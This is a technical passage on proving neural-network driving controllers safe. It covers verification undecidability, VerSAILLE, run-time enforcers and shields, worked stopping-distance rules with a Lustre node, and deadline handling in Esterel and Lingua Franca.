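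### Putting the network inside the proof

The alternative is to include the actual network in the model. A proof could then rely on this network braking in time, and might even show that the car reaches its destination. But no algorithm can decide for every network whether the resulting system is safe.

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove this even for a trivial plant that returns the network's output as its next input. The network consists of ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum z and output max(0, z), followed by an output layer that only computes weighted sums. They show that this network can imitate a *two-counter machine*, a minimal computer with two whole-number counters and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or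 stop the program. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it eventually stops.

The network receives the current line number and the two counters, and outputs their values one step later. To do this, it must detect which instruction comes next. If p is the line number and y = max(0, p − k + 1), then

max(0, y − 2·max(0, y − 1))

is 1 when p = k and 0 for every other whole number p. The network uses this value to switch on the neurons that carry out instruction k.

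Each pass through the control loop thus executes one instruction. The loop counts as unsafe once the line number reaches the stop instruction. An algorithm that could decide whether any given loop of this kind is safe could also decide whether any given two-counter program stops, and no algorithm can do that. The network needs only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. A single hidden layer is enough if the network may have more inputs and outputs.

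Some restrictions make partial answers possible. Schilling and Zimmermann consider plants whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the command, possibly with different functions in different modes. Such plants can describe adaptive cruise control, for example. For these plants, the problem is *semi-decidable*. An algorithm can check whether the system reaches an unsafe state after 0 steps, 1 step, 2 steps and so on. If the system is unsafe, the algorithm eventually reports this, but if it is safe, the algorithm runs forever.

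Treating the network as an arbitrary input makes the two-counter example trivial, because every state is then reachable in one step. But the analysis then returns "unsafe" even for programs that never stop. This approach makes the analysis easier, but it rejects some safe systems.

Many tools avoid the problem of unlimited time by checking a fixed number of steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) unrolls the control loop into one graph, with a copy of the network and the plant's equations for each step. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, computes upper and lower linear bounds for each nonlinear function and combines them across the graph. If the result is too imprecise, CLIPPER splits the problem into cases, such as whether a neuron's input is positive or negative, and analyses each separately.

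Unlike proof by arbitrary input, CLIPPER can check that a system reaches its goal as well as that it avoids unsafe states. It also improves significantly on earlier tools, but Akinwande and colleagues still call scalability the central obstacle because state-of-the-art tools do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous machines.

A specification ψ that says something useful about the network offers a middle way. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* gives the example of a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 units. The network N receives the current reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and outputs a change in velocity. The car stays on the road forever if

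|N(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25. This condition involves neither the wind nor the passage of time, so a network verifier can check it on its own. Proof by arbitrary input would fail here, since an arbitrary network could steer the car off the road.

### VerSAILLE: a proved envelope and a checked network

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that derives the network's specification from a *control envelope*, which describes the actions a controller may take in each state. The paper's main example is a car following another car.

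An engineer first proves the envelope safe with KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. The envelope always allows full braking, and it allows other accelerations if the gap and the relative speed meet certain conditions. The notation `a := *` gives the acceleration an arbitrary value, and a test then discards the values that the envelope forbids. The proof therefore covers every controller that stays within the envelope, however long it runs. It relies on the invariant that the car always keeps enough distance for emergency braking to prevent a crash.

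A tool called ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a formula that relates each state to the permitted accelerations. Finally, a network verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but where the network's output violates the formula. If there is no such state, the envelope's safety proof also applies to the network.

For the car approaching an obstacle, the invariant could be d > v²/16. The verifier would look for a distance and a speed that satisfy it, but for which the network proposes an acceleration a with

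d − 0.1v − 0.005a ≤ (v + 0.1a)²/16.

At 20 m/s and 27 m from the obstacle, a proposal of −1 m/s² preserves the invariant, but a proposal of 0 violates it because after one tick the car would be 25 m away and need all 25 m to stop.

The squared speed is a problem because the network verifiers available to Teuber and colleagues accepted only linear conditions. They developed Mosaic, an algorithm that approximates the curves with straight lines, divides the inputs into regions and passes a linear problem for each region to an ordinary verifier. The approximation can produce false counterexamples, which Mosaic then filters out. A ReLU network behaves like a single linear function in a small region around each counterexample, so an SMT solver can check the original nonlinear condition there without analysing the whole network.

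Teuber and colleagues tested the method on two networks for controlling the following car, with 128 and 256 neurons. Each analysis took 53 to 144 seconds. The larger network chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. They retrained it twice with extra practice in those situations, without having to change the proof of the envelope. The retrained network was safe except at very small gaps, where an emergency-braking backup could take over.

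The evaluation of VerSAILLE also included four tools that check safety only for a limited time. The only one to succeed took 711 seconds to prove that the car was safe for a tenth of a second, starting from 0.009% of the states. VerSAILLE's implementation covered all the states for unlimited time in 70 seconds.

The largest networks Teuber and colleagues checked had 270 neurons and gave pilots advice on avoiding collisions. They considered eight cases, which differed in the advice the pilot had already received, and assumed that the other aircraft was flying level. Two cases were safe and six were not. In one of the unsafe cases, the pilot has been told to climb, the network then advises a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. Another network, for steering an airship in wind, performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, which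 ordinary testing had not revealed.

VerSAILLE uses a pen-and-paper argument to connect the envelope proof to the network check. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* criticises this because no software checks that the two parts fit together. The paper's tool, Vehicle, generates both the network verifier's problem and the theorem prover's assumption from one specification. The paper uses Vehicle to prove the crosswind car safe in four theorem provers.

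### What network verifiers can handle

Verifiers have become much faster on small control networks. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five numerical inputs, that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. The original attempts to verify their properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved all 186 problems in the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

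The competition also included 12 problems in which a property had to hold across a control system's whole state space. Proofs that cover unlimited time often require this. Three tools solved all 12, proving six properties and finding counterexamples to the other six. The systems had two to six state variables, and their networks had at most about 4,000 parameters. A new input format can also express nonlinear conditions, and the 2026 problems included nonlinear adaptive cruise control.

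For camera images, one group of problems in the competition replaces the missing formula with an image generator. The generator turns a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings into an image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier must show that the estimate is close to the original distance. The best tools solved 20 of 21 such problems, on networks with up to 68 million parameters. But each result covers only a small range of distances and surroundings, and only images that the generator can produce.

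Network size alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard verification will be. On a deliberately hard set of 60 problems about small changes to individual images, the best tool solved 38, even though the networks had been trained to make verification easier. Driving models with billions of parameters present further difficulties. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes severe problems of both scale and specification when engineers try to verify large models directly.

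The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave an incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample at least once. The winner, α,β-CROWN, made one such error, and nnenum, which VerSAILLE's implementation uses, made 58.

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, so rounding makes some answers ambiguous. The organisers run the network on each proposed counterexample with a fixed reference program. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, they give the tool full points but don't treat the result as evidence against another tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs when they find that a property holds, much as Kind 2 can already produce certificates for Lustre programs.

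## Correcting unsafe outputs within the same tick

The wrapper has to replace unsafe proposals in the tick they arrive if it is to guarantee d > 0 whatever the policy proposes. An *enforcer* is a component that edits values at run time so that a stated property always holds.

*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) proposes an enforcer that only changes values within a tick and never halts or delays anything. Many enforcers for ordinary software stop the program when it is about to break a rule, or hold back an action until it becomes acceptable, but neither method works for a moving car.

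### One tick of a synchronous enforcer

The engineer states the property as a *safety automaton*, a state machine that reads the inputs and outputs of each tick. It has one violation state, which it can never leave, so it works much like an observer. The enforcer treats the program as a black box and runs it through a function called `ptick`. Each tick has four steps:

1. Read the inputs. If no output could avoid a violation with these inputs, replace them with inputs for which a safe output exists.
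2. Call `ptick` once with the resulting inputs.
3. Read the program's outputs. If they would cause a violation, replace them with outputs that don't.
4. Release the final inputs and outputs, and move the automaton to its next state.

One of the paper's examples applies to the car if we rename its signals. `Clear` and `Obstacle` are inputs from a distance sensor, and `Accelerate` is an output. The property forbids `Obstacle` from occurring in the same tick as either `Clear` or `Accelerate`. If `Obstacle` arrives and the program responds with `Accelerate`, the enforcer removes `Accelerate`.

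Pinisetty and colleagues define an enforcer by five requirements. Here σ is the sequence of input–output pairs the enforcer has received, and E(σ) is the sequence it has released.

- **Soundness:** E(σ) satisfies the property for every σ.
- **Transparency:** if E(σ) followed by the next pair (x, y) satisfies the property, the enforcer releases (x, y) unchanged.
- **Instantaneity:** E(σ) is exactly as long as σ, so the enforcer never delays, drops or adds a pair.
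- **Monotonicity:** if σ′ extends σ, then E(σ′) extends E(σ), so the enforcer cannot take back anything it has released.
- **Causality:** the enforcer settles the inputs before it calls the program, and edits the outputs afterwards.

Transparency still applies after an edit, because the enforcer has to compare each new pair with what it has actually released. If the definition protected only sequences that had been correct from the start, the enforcer could change anything after the policy's first mistake. The enforcer can still choose among safe replacements, and this choice matters for the car.

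### When a property is enforceable

Suppose the automaton has a state from which every combination of inputs and outputs leads to a violation. If a sequence leads to this dead end without violating the property, transparency forces the enforcer to let it through. In the next tick, no edit can help. Pinisetty and colleagues prove that a property is enforceable exactly when it has no dead ends:

for every reachable state q except the violation state, at least one pair (x, y) leads from q to a state that is not the violation state.

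If the condition holds, the enforcer always has a safe pair. If it fails, engineers can try to repair the property by treating every dead end as a violation. This may create new dead ends one tick earlier, so the repair algorithm repeats this step until none remain. If the initial state becomes a dead end, no repair exists.

The car's requirement d > 0 has many dead ends. At 20 m/s, the car covers 1.96 m in one tick even under full braking, so the first round of repairs removes every state at that speed with 1.96 m or less to go. After the second round the limit is 3.84 m, and after 25 rounds it is 25 m, the full stopping distance. Further rounds change nothing at this speed because the car has stopped by then. (The algorithm needs a finite automaton, so an engineer would have to divide distance and speed into small steps.)

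### What an enforcer costs

Pinisetty and colleagues added enforcers to programs in SCCharts, a synchronous language based on state diagrams, and ran them on a 1 GHz embedded processor. These are some of the mean times per tick:

| Program | Without enforcer (µs) | With enforcer (µs) | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty program, no properties | 0.654 | 0.752 | 15% |
| ABRO | 1.208 | 1.565 | 30% |
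| Faulty heart model | 1.346 | 1.869 | 39% |
| Traffic light | 4.039 | 4.707 | 17% |
| Pacemaker | 7.302 | 8.318 | 14% |
| Pacemaker with faulty heart | 9.195 | 10.306 | 12% |

The percentages look large only because the programs are so short. No enforcer added more than 1.2 µs on average, or about a hundred-thousandth of the car's 100 ms tick. The averages come from five runs of 1,000 ticks with random inputs, so an engineer would still need a worst-case bound. The enforcers also handled only signals without values, whereas the car's acceleration has a numeric value.

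### The danger of editing sensor readings

Suppose a faulty sensor sends `Clear` and `Obstacle` in the same tick. No output can satisfy the property, so the enforcer has to change the inputs. It can keep `Clear`, keep `Obstacle` or remove both, and the basic algorithm picks one at random. If it keeps `Clear`, the car may accelerate towards a real obstacle and crash. The enforcer is still formally sound, because the released sequence satisfies the property.

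Pinisetty and colleagues defend editing inputs because sensors fail and attackers can manipulate them. In their pacemaker experiment, the faulty heart sends signals from two chambers at once, and the enforcer removes the contradiction before the pacemaker reacts. This protects the program from inputs its designers may not have considered, but the enforcer has no extra information about which signal is right.

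Engineers can reduce the danger by choosing the replacements themselves. Pinisetty and colleagues suggest storing one replacement per situation in a table to make the enforcer deterministic. They fill the table at random, but an engineer could fill it with the most cautious option, here `Obstacle` alone. For numerical readings, the cautious choice is a shorter distance or a higher speed.

*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) avoids the problem by assuming that the original readings are correct. Its enforcers protect industrial plants from controllers that malware may have taken over. Each runs on separate hardware with no internet or USB connection, and can correct, suppress or insert commands. The malware may falsify readings inside the controller, but attacks on the sensors or the sensor network are outside the paper's scope.

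### Shields and the safety game

A *shield* is an enforcer that engineers compute by solving a game between the controller and its environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues designed shields for reinforcement learning policies in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

The game combines the safety automaton with an *abstraction*, a simplified model that includes everything the real environment might do. In each round, the environment chooses an observation that the model allows, and then the controller chooses an action. The controller loses if the game reaches an unsafe state. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the controller can keep the game out of unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does.

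An algorithm finds the winning region by starting with all safe states. It removes any state where the environment can make a choice after which no controller action leads to a remaining state, and repeats until nothing changes. The shield then allows an action exactly when the next state is in the winning region.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank with an outflow of up to 1 litre per second. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because the tank could fill up before the valve is allowed to close. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

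A shield can act before or after the policy chooses. A *preemptive* shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the policy's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. The post-posed version suits an existing driving policy because the policy needs no changes. It can also accept a ranked list of proposals and pick the first safe one. With a preemptive shield, the wrapper still has to check the network's choice if the network might ignore the list.

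Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far could turn that action into a violation.

### How the guarantees differ

The synchronous enforcer and the shield both remove states from which safety is impossible, but they treat inputs differently:

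- The enforcer requires that in every remaining state, *some* input has a safe output.
- The shield requires that in every remaining state, *every* input the environment model allows has a safe output.

The enforcer can enforce the property "the car is standing still whenever `Obstacle` is present" by deleting `Obstacle`, even though a moving car can't stop instantly. In the shield's game, a moving car is in a losing state if an obstacle may appear at any time. Engineers who forbid the enforcer to edit sensor readings also need the shield's stricter condition.

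Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) explain in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that traditional enforcers step in when the observed sequence is about to violate the property, which may be too late for a physical system. A shield can step in earlier, but only if it has a model of the environment. If the real environment departs from the model, the game counts this as a win for the controller, so the guarantee no longer applies.

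Shields can also be too large to compute in advance. Könighofer and colleagues describe an alternative that analyses the next few steps while the system is running, but its computing time has no worst-case bound. They recommend it for systems that can safely pause until the analysis finishes, which a moving car can't do.

### A rule for the car

The car's winning region is the invariant from the VerSAILLE example: the car must always have room to stop. Let g be the gap to a point slightly in front of the obstacle, so that g = 0 is still safe. T is the length of a tick and b the strongest braking. The winning region is

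g ≥ v²/(2b).

The wrapper allows an acceleration a only if

g ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The first two terms on the right are the distance the car covers during the tick, and the last term is the distance it then needs to stop. With T = 0.1 s, b = 8 m/s² and a speed of 20 m/s, the required gap is 27.5 m for a = +2 m/s², 27.0 m for a = 0 and 25.0 m for full braking.

The proof has two parts. First, suppose the rule allows a. The next gap is g′ = g − vT − aT²/2 and the next speed is v′ = v + aT, so the rule becomes g′ ≥ v′²/(2b). This means the car is still in the winning region one tick later.

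Second, the wrapper must always have an allowed action left. For full braking, a = −b, the right-hand side of the rule is

vT − bT²/2 + (v − bT)²/(2b) = v²/(2b).

This is at most g everywhere in the winning region, so full braking is always allowed. If the car stops partway through the tick, it travels exactly v²/(2b), which is also at most g. By induction, a car that starts in the winning region never leaves it, and g never becomes negative.

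In Lustre, a cautious version of the enforcer takes one node:

```
node Enforce(g, v, a: real) returns (cmd: real);
var safe: bool;
let
  safe = a >= -8.0 and a <= 2.0 and v + 0.1*a >= 0.0
     and g >= 0.1*v + 0.005*a + (v + 0.1*a)*(v + 0.1*a)/16.0;
  cmd = if safe then a else -8.0;
tel
```

The condition `v + 0.1*a >= 0.0` is needed because the formula slightly underestimates the distance when gentle braking stops the car within a tick. The node uses full braking in those cases, which makes it a little stricter than transparency permits.

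An enforcer can also choose the safe acceleration closest to the proposal. The required gap grows with a, so this is the largest a that the rule allows. Solving the rule as an equation for the next speed gives

v′ = (√(b²T² + 8bg − 4bvT) − bT) / 2, and a = (v′ − v)/T.

At 20 m/s and a gap of 26 m, the corrected next speed is 19.604 m/s, so the wrapper changes a proposed acceleration of +2 m/s² to about −3.96 m/s². The implementation should round towards harder braking, because an acceleration of exactly −3.96 m/s² would need a gap about a thousandth of a millimetre longer than 26 m.

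This rule also fixes the earlier run in which the gap starts at 100 m and the policy always proposes +2 m/s². The closest-value enforcer lets the car accelerate until tick 26, when the gap is 41.2 m and the speed is 25.2 m/s. It then changes the proposal to about −3.05 m/s², brakes at −8 m/s² from the next tick on, and stops the car at the end of the gap.

### The highway experiment

The car's rule closely resembles a standard traffic model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which computes a safe distance to the vehicle in front. If that vehicle is stationary, the RSS distance is the right-hand side of the car's rule with *a* set to the maximum acceleration. RSS is stricter because it assumes this maximum whatever the controller proposes. At 20 m/s and a gap of 27.2 m, RSS requires the car to brake, while the car's rule would accept a proposed acceleration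 of 0.

*Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, tests RSS rules on neural agents. The agents and the simulator came from a shared case study for the ABZ 2025 conference on formal methods. The base agent was trained with rewards for speed and penalties for collisions, while an adversarial agent was trained with rewards for collisions. At each step, the agent chose to speed up, slow down, change lane or do nothing, and the enforcer could replace that choice.

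Each run lasted up to 100 simulated seconds. The agents crashed in 210 of 400 runs without an enforcer, and in 1 of 800 runs with one. The adversarial agents crashed in every unenforced run, which accounts for 200 of the 210 crashes. The base agent crashed in 10 of 100 unenforced runs on three lanes and never on a single lane. The results are therefore mainly evidence that an enforcer can control a policy that is trying to crash. They give little indication of how much an enforcer helps a reasonable driver.

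The one remaining crash happened because the simulator reports only the four nearest vehicles ahead. The vehicle in the car's own lane came into view too late, and the agent was making only one decision per second. With two decisions per second, there were no crashes in the original 50 runs of this setup or in 50 more.

Bombarda and colleagues also used a model checker to prove statements about the enforcer, such as "if the distance is at most the RSS distance, the next action is to slow down". These proofs show that the enforcer follows its rules, but not that the rules prevent collisions. That would require a proof about the motion of the vehicles.

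The computing time was modest for a simulation but would be significant in the car. The slowest configuration added an average of 6.07 seconds per run, or about 30 ms for each of its 200 decisions, including communication with a separate server that runs the rules. That would take up almost a third of a 100 ms tick.

Enforcement sometimes made the agents drive much less far. These are the average distances on a single lane with one decision per second:

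| Enforcer's rules | Base agent | Adversarial agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.97 km | 0.08 km, ending in a crash |
| Slow down below the worst-case RSS distance | 0.08 km | 1.34 km |
| Slow down below the current RSS distance | 0.89 km | 1.47 km |
| Same, but also speed up when far behind | 1.44 km | 1.47 km |

The worst-case rule made the car drop back until it no longer detected any vehicle ahead. The enforcer was inactive in that situation, and the base agent slowed to a stop. Adding a rule to speed up solved the problem, but the enforcer then changed 40% of the base agent's decisions. Many of those decisions were safe, so this enforcer is not transparent with respect to collisions.

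### Enforcers for separate neural modules

*Exploring Policy-based training and enforcement of Compositional Neural Networks* (Chatterjee, 2024) divides a driving system into modules for following another car, deciding whether to change lanes, and carrying out the change. A synchronous enforcer checks the output of each module.

The enforcer for car following shows why a property must account for the car's braking limit. It accepts any acceleration while the gap is at least 2 m. Below that, it replaces the acceleration with −u²/(2·gap), where u is the speed. This value can always be computed, so the automaton has no dead ends. But at a gap of 2 m, a car that brakes at no more than 8 m/s² can carry out the command only if u is below about 5.7 m/s. At 20 m/s, it would have to brake at 100 m/s². An enforcer for a real car has to restrict its replacements to what the brakes can do, which creates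 dead ends and forces it to act earlier.

Chatterjee also trained the lane-change networks on the rules that the enforcer applies. Chatterjee reports 71% and 83% adherence on test data and concludes that this training helps, but the slides label both figures "not trained with policy", presumably by mistake. Even with 83% adherence, the enforcer would have many outputs to correct.

### Acting between ticks

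An enforcer that acts only at ticks may be too slow if the ticks are long. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) extends enforcement to *hybrid* systems, which combine discrete modes with continuous motion. In its automata, each mode has equations for how speed and distance change, and an *invariant*, a condition that must hold while the system is in that mode. The enforcer can suppress or postpone a command at a tick. Between ticks, it inserts a command at the moment an invariant would otherwise fail.

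In their example, a car follows another that travels at a constant 13.9 m/s, and must stay more than 10 m behind it. Ticks are one second apart, and a scripted faulty controller issues the commands. The enforcer intervenes as follows:

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Command from controller | Enforcer's action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 98.9 | Accelerate | Postpones the command |
| 1.29 | 100.0 | None | Releases the postponed command |
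| 5.22 | 100.0 | None | Inserts "cruise" |
| 9.00 | 79.2 | Accelerate | Suppresses the command |
| 10.67 | 70.0 | None | Inserts "decelerate" |

The average response took 4.67 ms. The example doesn't involve a neural policy, but it shows how conservative such rules can be. At 1.00 s the car is doing 10 m/s, slower than the car ahead, so the gap is growing. The enforcer still postpones the acceleration because the automaton allows it only when the gap exceeds 100 m. The enforcer is transparent with respect to the automaton, which is much stricter than "stay more than 10 m behind".

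Sarwar and colleagues had to adapt the definition of an enforcer. Their version of instantaneity allows more output events than input events, and their version of transparency also forbids unnecessary insertions. A property is enforceable if every state that satisfies its mode's invariant has an action leading to another such state. The enforcer has to predict how the system will move, and this can be computed exactly only for certain classes of hybrid automata, including timed automata.

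The car approaching an obstacle doesn't need insertions between ticks, because its rule already accounts for the distance it covers during a tick.

### Late interventions

Editing the output as little as possible can make the ride unpleasant. After the edit to −3.96 m/s² at a gap of 26 m, the car is exactly on the boundary of the winning region. From then on, the only allowed action is full braking, even if the policy now proposes a sensible −5 m/s², so the passengers experience an emergency stop lasting about two and a half seconds.

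*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most post-posed shields intervene only when the policy is about to take an unsafe action, and may then force it onto a safe but poor path. The paper proposes a predictive shield as an improvement.

A simpler remedy is to use a smaller b in the car's rule. With b = 3 m/s², the car can always stop with gentler braking, and the same proof applies because the real brakes are stronger. But at 20 m/s, the gap required for a = 0 rises from 27.0 to 68.7 m, so the wrapper would override a policy that would have braked later but still safely. Engineers can also send the policy the largest acceleration that the rule currently allows, so that it can slow the car before the wrapper has to act.

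### Training with or without the shield

A policy trained without a shield may propose many unsafe actions, and the corrections may take it into situations that were rare in training. Training with the shield avoids this mismatch, but engineers then have to decide what the policy should learn from a correction.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the policy for the unsafe proposal or giving it the reward earned by the safe replacement. With the second option, unsafe proposals can become part of an optimal policy. The car's policy might learn to propose +2 all the time and leave the braking to the wrapper. Penalties discourage this but don't guarantee that the policy stops making unsafe proposals. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

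In the experiments, shielded policies performed at least as well as unshielded ones. In a simulated car that learned to drive around a block, the unshielded policy was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one learned faster and never crashed. Penalties sometimes hurt performance. In one grid world, only the policy that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path.

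Later work mostly agrees. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents in a world with lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. The shielded agents had only a few violations. These occurred because the shields were *probabilistic*, meaning they block an action only if its estimated risk is above a threshold. This is a weaker guarantee than the car's rule gives.

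*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies learned from a fixed set of recorded data. Shielding helped most when data was scarce. With enough data, shielded and unshielded policies performed about equally well, so the shield did not prevent near-optimal behaviour in these tests.

The results are less clear when the shield also has to learn its model of the environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this creates a trade-off between safety and exploration, because improving the model may require the agent to try actions that the shield currently blocks. The car avoids this problem as long as its braking strength is known in advance.

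Keeping the rules in a separate shield also lets engineers tighten the car's rule without retraining the network, although the shield may then have to correct the network's outputs more often. *Follow the STARs* (2025) points out that methods which build the specification into training have to produce a new policy whenever the specification changes.

### When rules conflict

Real vehicles have to follow several rules at once. The enforcer that Bombarda and colleagues built runs all its rules in parallel, and they write to the same output. If one rule sets that output to "slow down" and another sets it to "change lane", the program has no consistent result. The researchers prevented this conflict by making the rules' conditions mutually exclusive. For example, if the vehicle ahead is too close and the lane to the right is free, the car changes lane instead of slowing down.

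This removes the contradiction, but someone still has to show that the preferred action is safe. The enforcer treats the right lane as free if it would detect no vehicle ahead after the change. It doesn't check for vehicles approaching from behind, because the simulator reports only vehicles in front.

Conflicts can also develop over several ticks. Suppose a comfort rule lets the acceleration fall by at most 2 m/s² per tick. A car accelerating at 2 m/s² then takes five ticks to reach full braking at −8 m/s². From 20 m/s, it needs almost 30 m to stop, compared with 25 m with immediate full braking. If the wrapper enforces the distance rule and the comfort rule separately, the car can reach a point where the distance rule requires full braking but the comfort rule forbids it.

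Engineers can avoid this by solving one game for both rules, with the previous acceleration as part of the state. The combined winning region excludes the states in which the rules would clash, so the wrapper starts braking earlier. If the car starts outside this region, no enforcer can guarantee both rules, so engineers have to rank them, and the comfort rule should have lower priority.

An algorithm can find such conflicts before the car drives if the rules are written as finite automata. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that in a rule language with two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero, no algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether it ever forbids anything. The proof uses the same two-counter machines that make neural control loops undecidable. Engineers who want to check a wrapper's rules automatically therefore need to restrict the language the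 rules are written in.

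## Running the network outside the tick

An enforcer can correct a proposal in the tick it arrives, but large driving models often take several ticks to produce one. Nobody has proven an upper limit on how long they take. The wrapper therefore has to start the network as a separate task, keep ticking while it runs, and have a safe command ready in case no proposal arrives.

### Esterel's exec statement

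Esterel's `exec` statement starts an external task and waits for it to finish, while other parallel branches of the program continue to react in every tick. Berry, Ramesh and Shyamasundar (1993), in *Communicating Reactive Processes*, give the example of moving a robot arm to a new position, which takes far too long to treat as instantaneous. Three signals connect the program to the task:

- The program emits a *start* signal when control reaches the `exec` statement.
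- The environment sends a *return* signal when the task finishes, and the `exec` statement ends in that tick.
- The program emits a *kill* signal if something aborts the `exec` statement before the task finishes.

The return signal can't arrive in the same tick the task starts. If another statement aborts the `exec` statement in that tick, the program emits neither a start nor a kill signal, and the task never runs.

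Managing the task depends on the operating system, so Esterel leaves it to the engineer, who writes C functions to start and kill the task and, optionally, to suspend and resume it (Berry, 2000, *The Esterel v5 91 System Manual*). The task writes its result to a temporary copy of the program's variable. The program copies the result into the variable itself only when the return signal arrives and nothing has aborted the statement, so a killed task can't leave a half-written acceleration in the wrapper.

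The compiled program handles a return signal as an ordinary input, so a proof that allows any tick to pass without an answer does not need a bound on the network's running time.

### On time, late and never

Here is a wrapper for the car with a deadline of five ticks, or 500 ms, and a default proposal of −3 m/s². The declarations are left out:

```
loop
  abort
    exec POLICY(a)(?Image) return Answer;
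    emit Proposal(a)
  when 5 tick do
    emit Proposal(-3.0)
  end abort
end loop
||
loop
  emit Command(ENFORCE(?Gap, ?Speed, ?Proposal))
each tick
```

The upper branch sends the current camera image to the network and waits for `Answer`. If the answer comes in time, the branch emits the network's acceleration as the new proposal. Otherwise it kills the task and emits the default. In both cases it immediately restarts the network with a new image.

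The lower branch sends a command in every tick. An Esterel signal keeps its last value until the program emits a new one, so `?Proposal` is always the most recent proposal. `ENFORCE` applies the car's stopping rule to this proposal, using the current gap and speed.

Suppose the proposal is 0 when the network starts in tick 0. The table traces the program for a network that takes 151 ms, like the optimised version of Alpamayo 1.5, one that takes 717 ms, like the original, and one that has crashed:

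| Tick | 151 ms | 717 ms | Crashed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Task starts | Task starts | Task starts |
| 1 | Proposal stays at 0 | Proposal stays at 0 | Proposal stays at 0 |
| 2 | Answer becomes the proposal; new task starts | Proposal stays at 0 | Proposal stays at 0 |
| 4 | Next answer becomes the proposal; new task starts | Proposal stays at 0 | Proposal stays at 0 |
| 5 | Proposal stays the same | Task killed; proposal becomes −3; new task starts | Task killed; proposal becomes −3; new task starts |
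| 10 | New answers continue every two ticks | Task killed again | Task killed again |

The wrapper treats the slow network exactly like the crashed one. The slow network could deliver an answer every eight ticks, but the wrapper kills it after five each time, so the car brakes to a stop. An engineer who wants to use this network has to set the deadline to at least nine ticks. (With eight, the answer and the deadline would fall in the same tick, and `abort` would discard the answer.)

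Killing the task can also go wrong. If the graphics processor can't interrupt a running task, the first run in the 717 ms case might continue after tick 5 and report its result in tick 8. By then the program is waiting for the second run, which uses the same return signal, so it would accept the old answer as the new one. It would treat the answer as three ticks old when the image behind it was eight ticks old, and at 20 m/s the car travels 16 m in that time. Berry warns that two runs of a task can overlap when a program kills and restarts it in the same tick, and leaves the user to manage them. A simple solution is to number the runs and discard any answer whose number isn't current.

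### Deadlines in Lingua Franca

Lingua Franca, the coordination language that PRETVM compiles into timed schedules, has built-in deadlines. Its programs consist of *reactions*, pieces of ordinary code that run in response to timestamped events. The timestamps define *logical time*, which determines the order of events, while the computer's clock measures *physical time*.

A deadline limits how much physical time may pass between an event's timestamp and the start of the reaction to it. In an example from *Deterministic Coordination across Multiple Timelines* (Lohstroh, Bateni and colleagues, 2024), a controller processes a sensor reading and sends a command to an actuator. If the actuator's reaction can't start within 100 ms of the reading's timestamp, a violation handler runs instead.

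This keeps the actuator from acting on a late command, but the handler has to wait for the same input as the reaction it replaces. If the controller calls a network that takes 717 ms, the handler runs after 717 ms, and it never runs if the network never finishes.

A newer feature covers missing inputs. Paladino, Li and Lee (2026), in *Maxwait*, describe a limit on how long one part of a distributed program waits for the others. A component can process an event with timestamp t as soon as one of these conditions holds:

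- Every input has delivered a message with timestamp t or later.
- The component's own clock has reached t + maxwait.

If a message arrives after the component has moved past the message's timestamp, the component runs a separate handler for tardy messages. A wrapper with its own timer could use this mechanism to continue without the policy's answer.

The right limit depends on what happens if the component keeps waiting. In one example, an aircraft door must not open until a camera has checked for a boarding ramp, because opening an armed door would deploy the escape slide. Paladino and colleagues set the limit to `forever`, since keeping the door shut is safer than opening it without the check. A moving car can't wait indefinitely, so it needs a finite limit.

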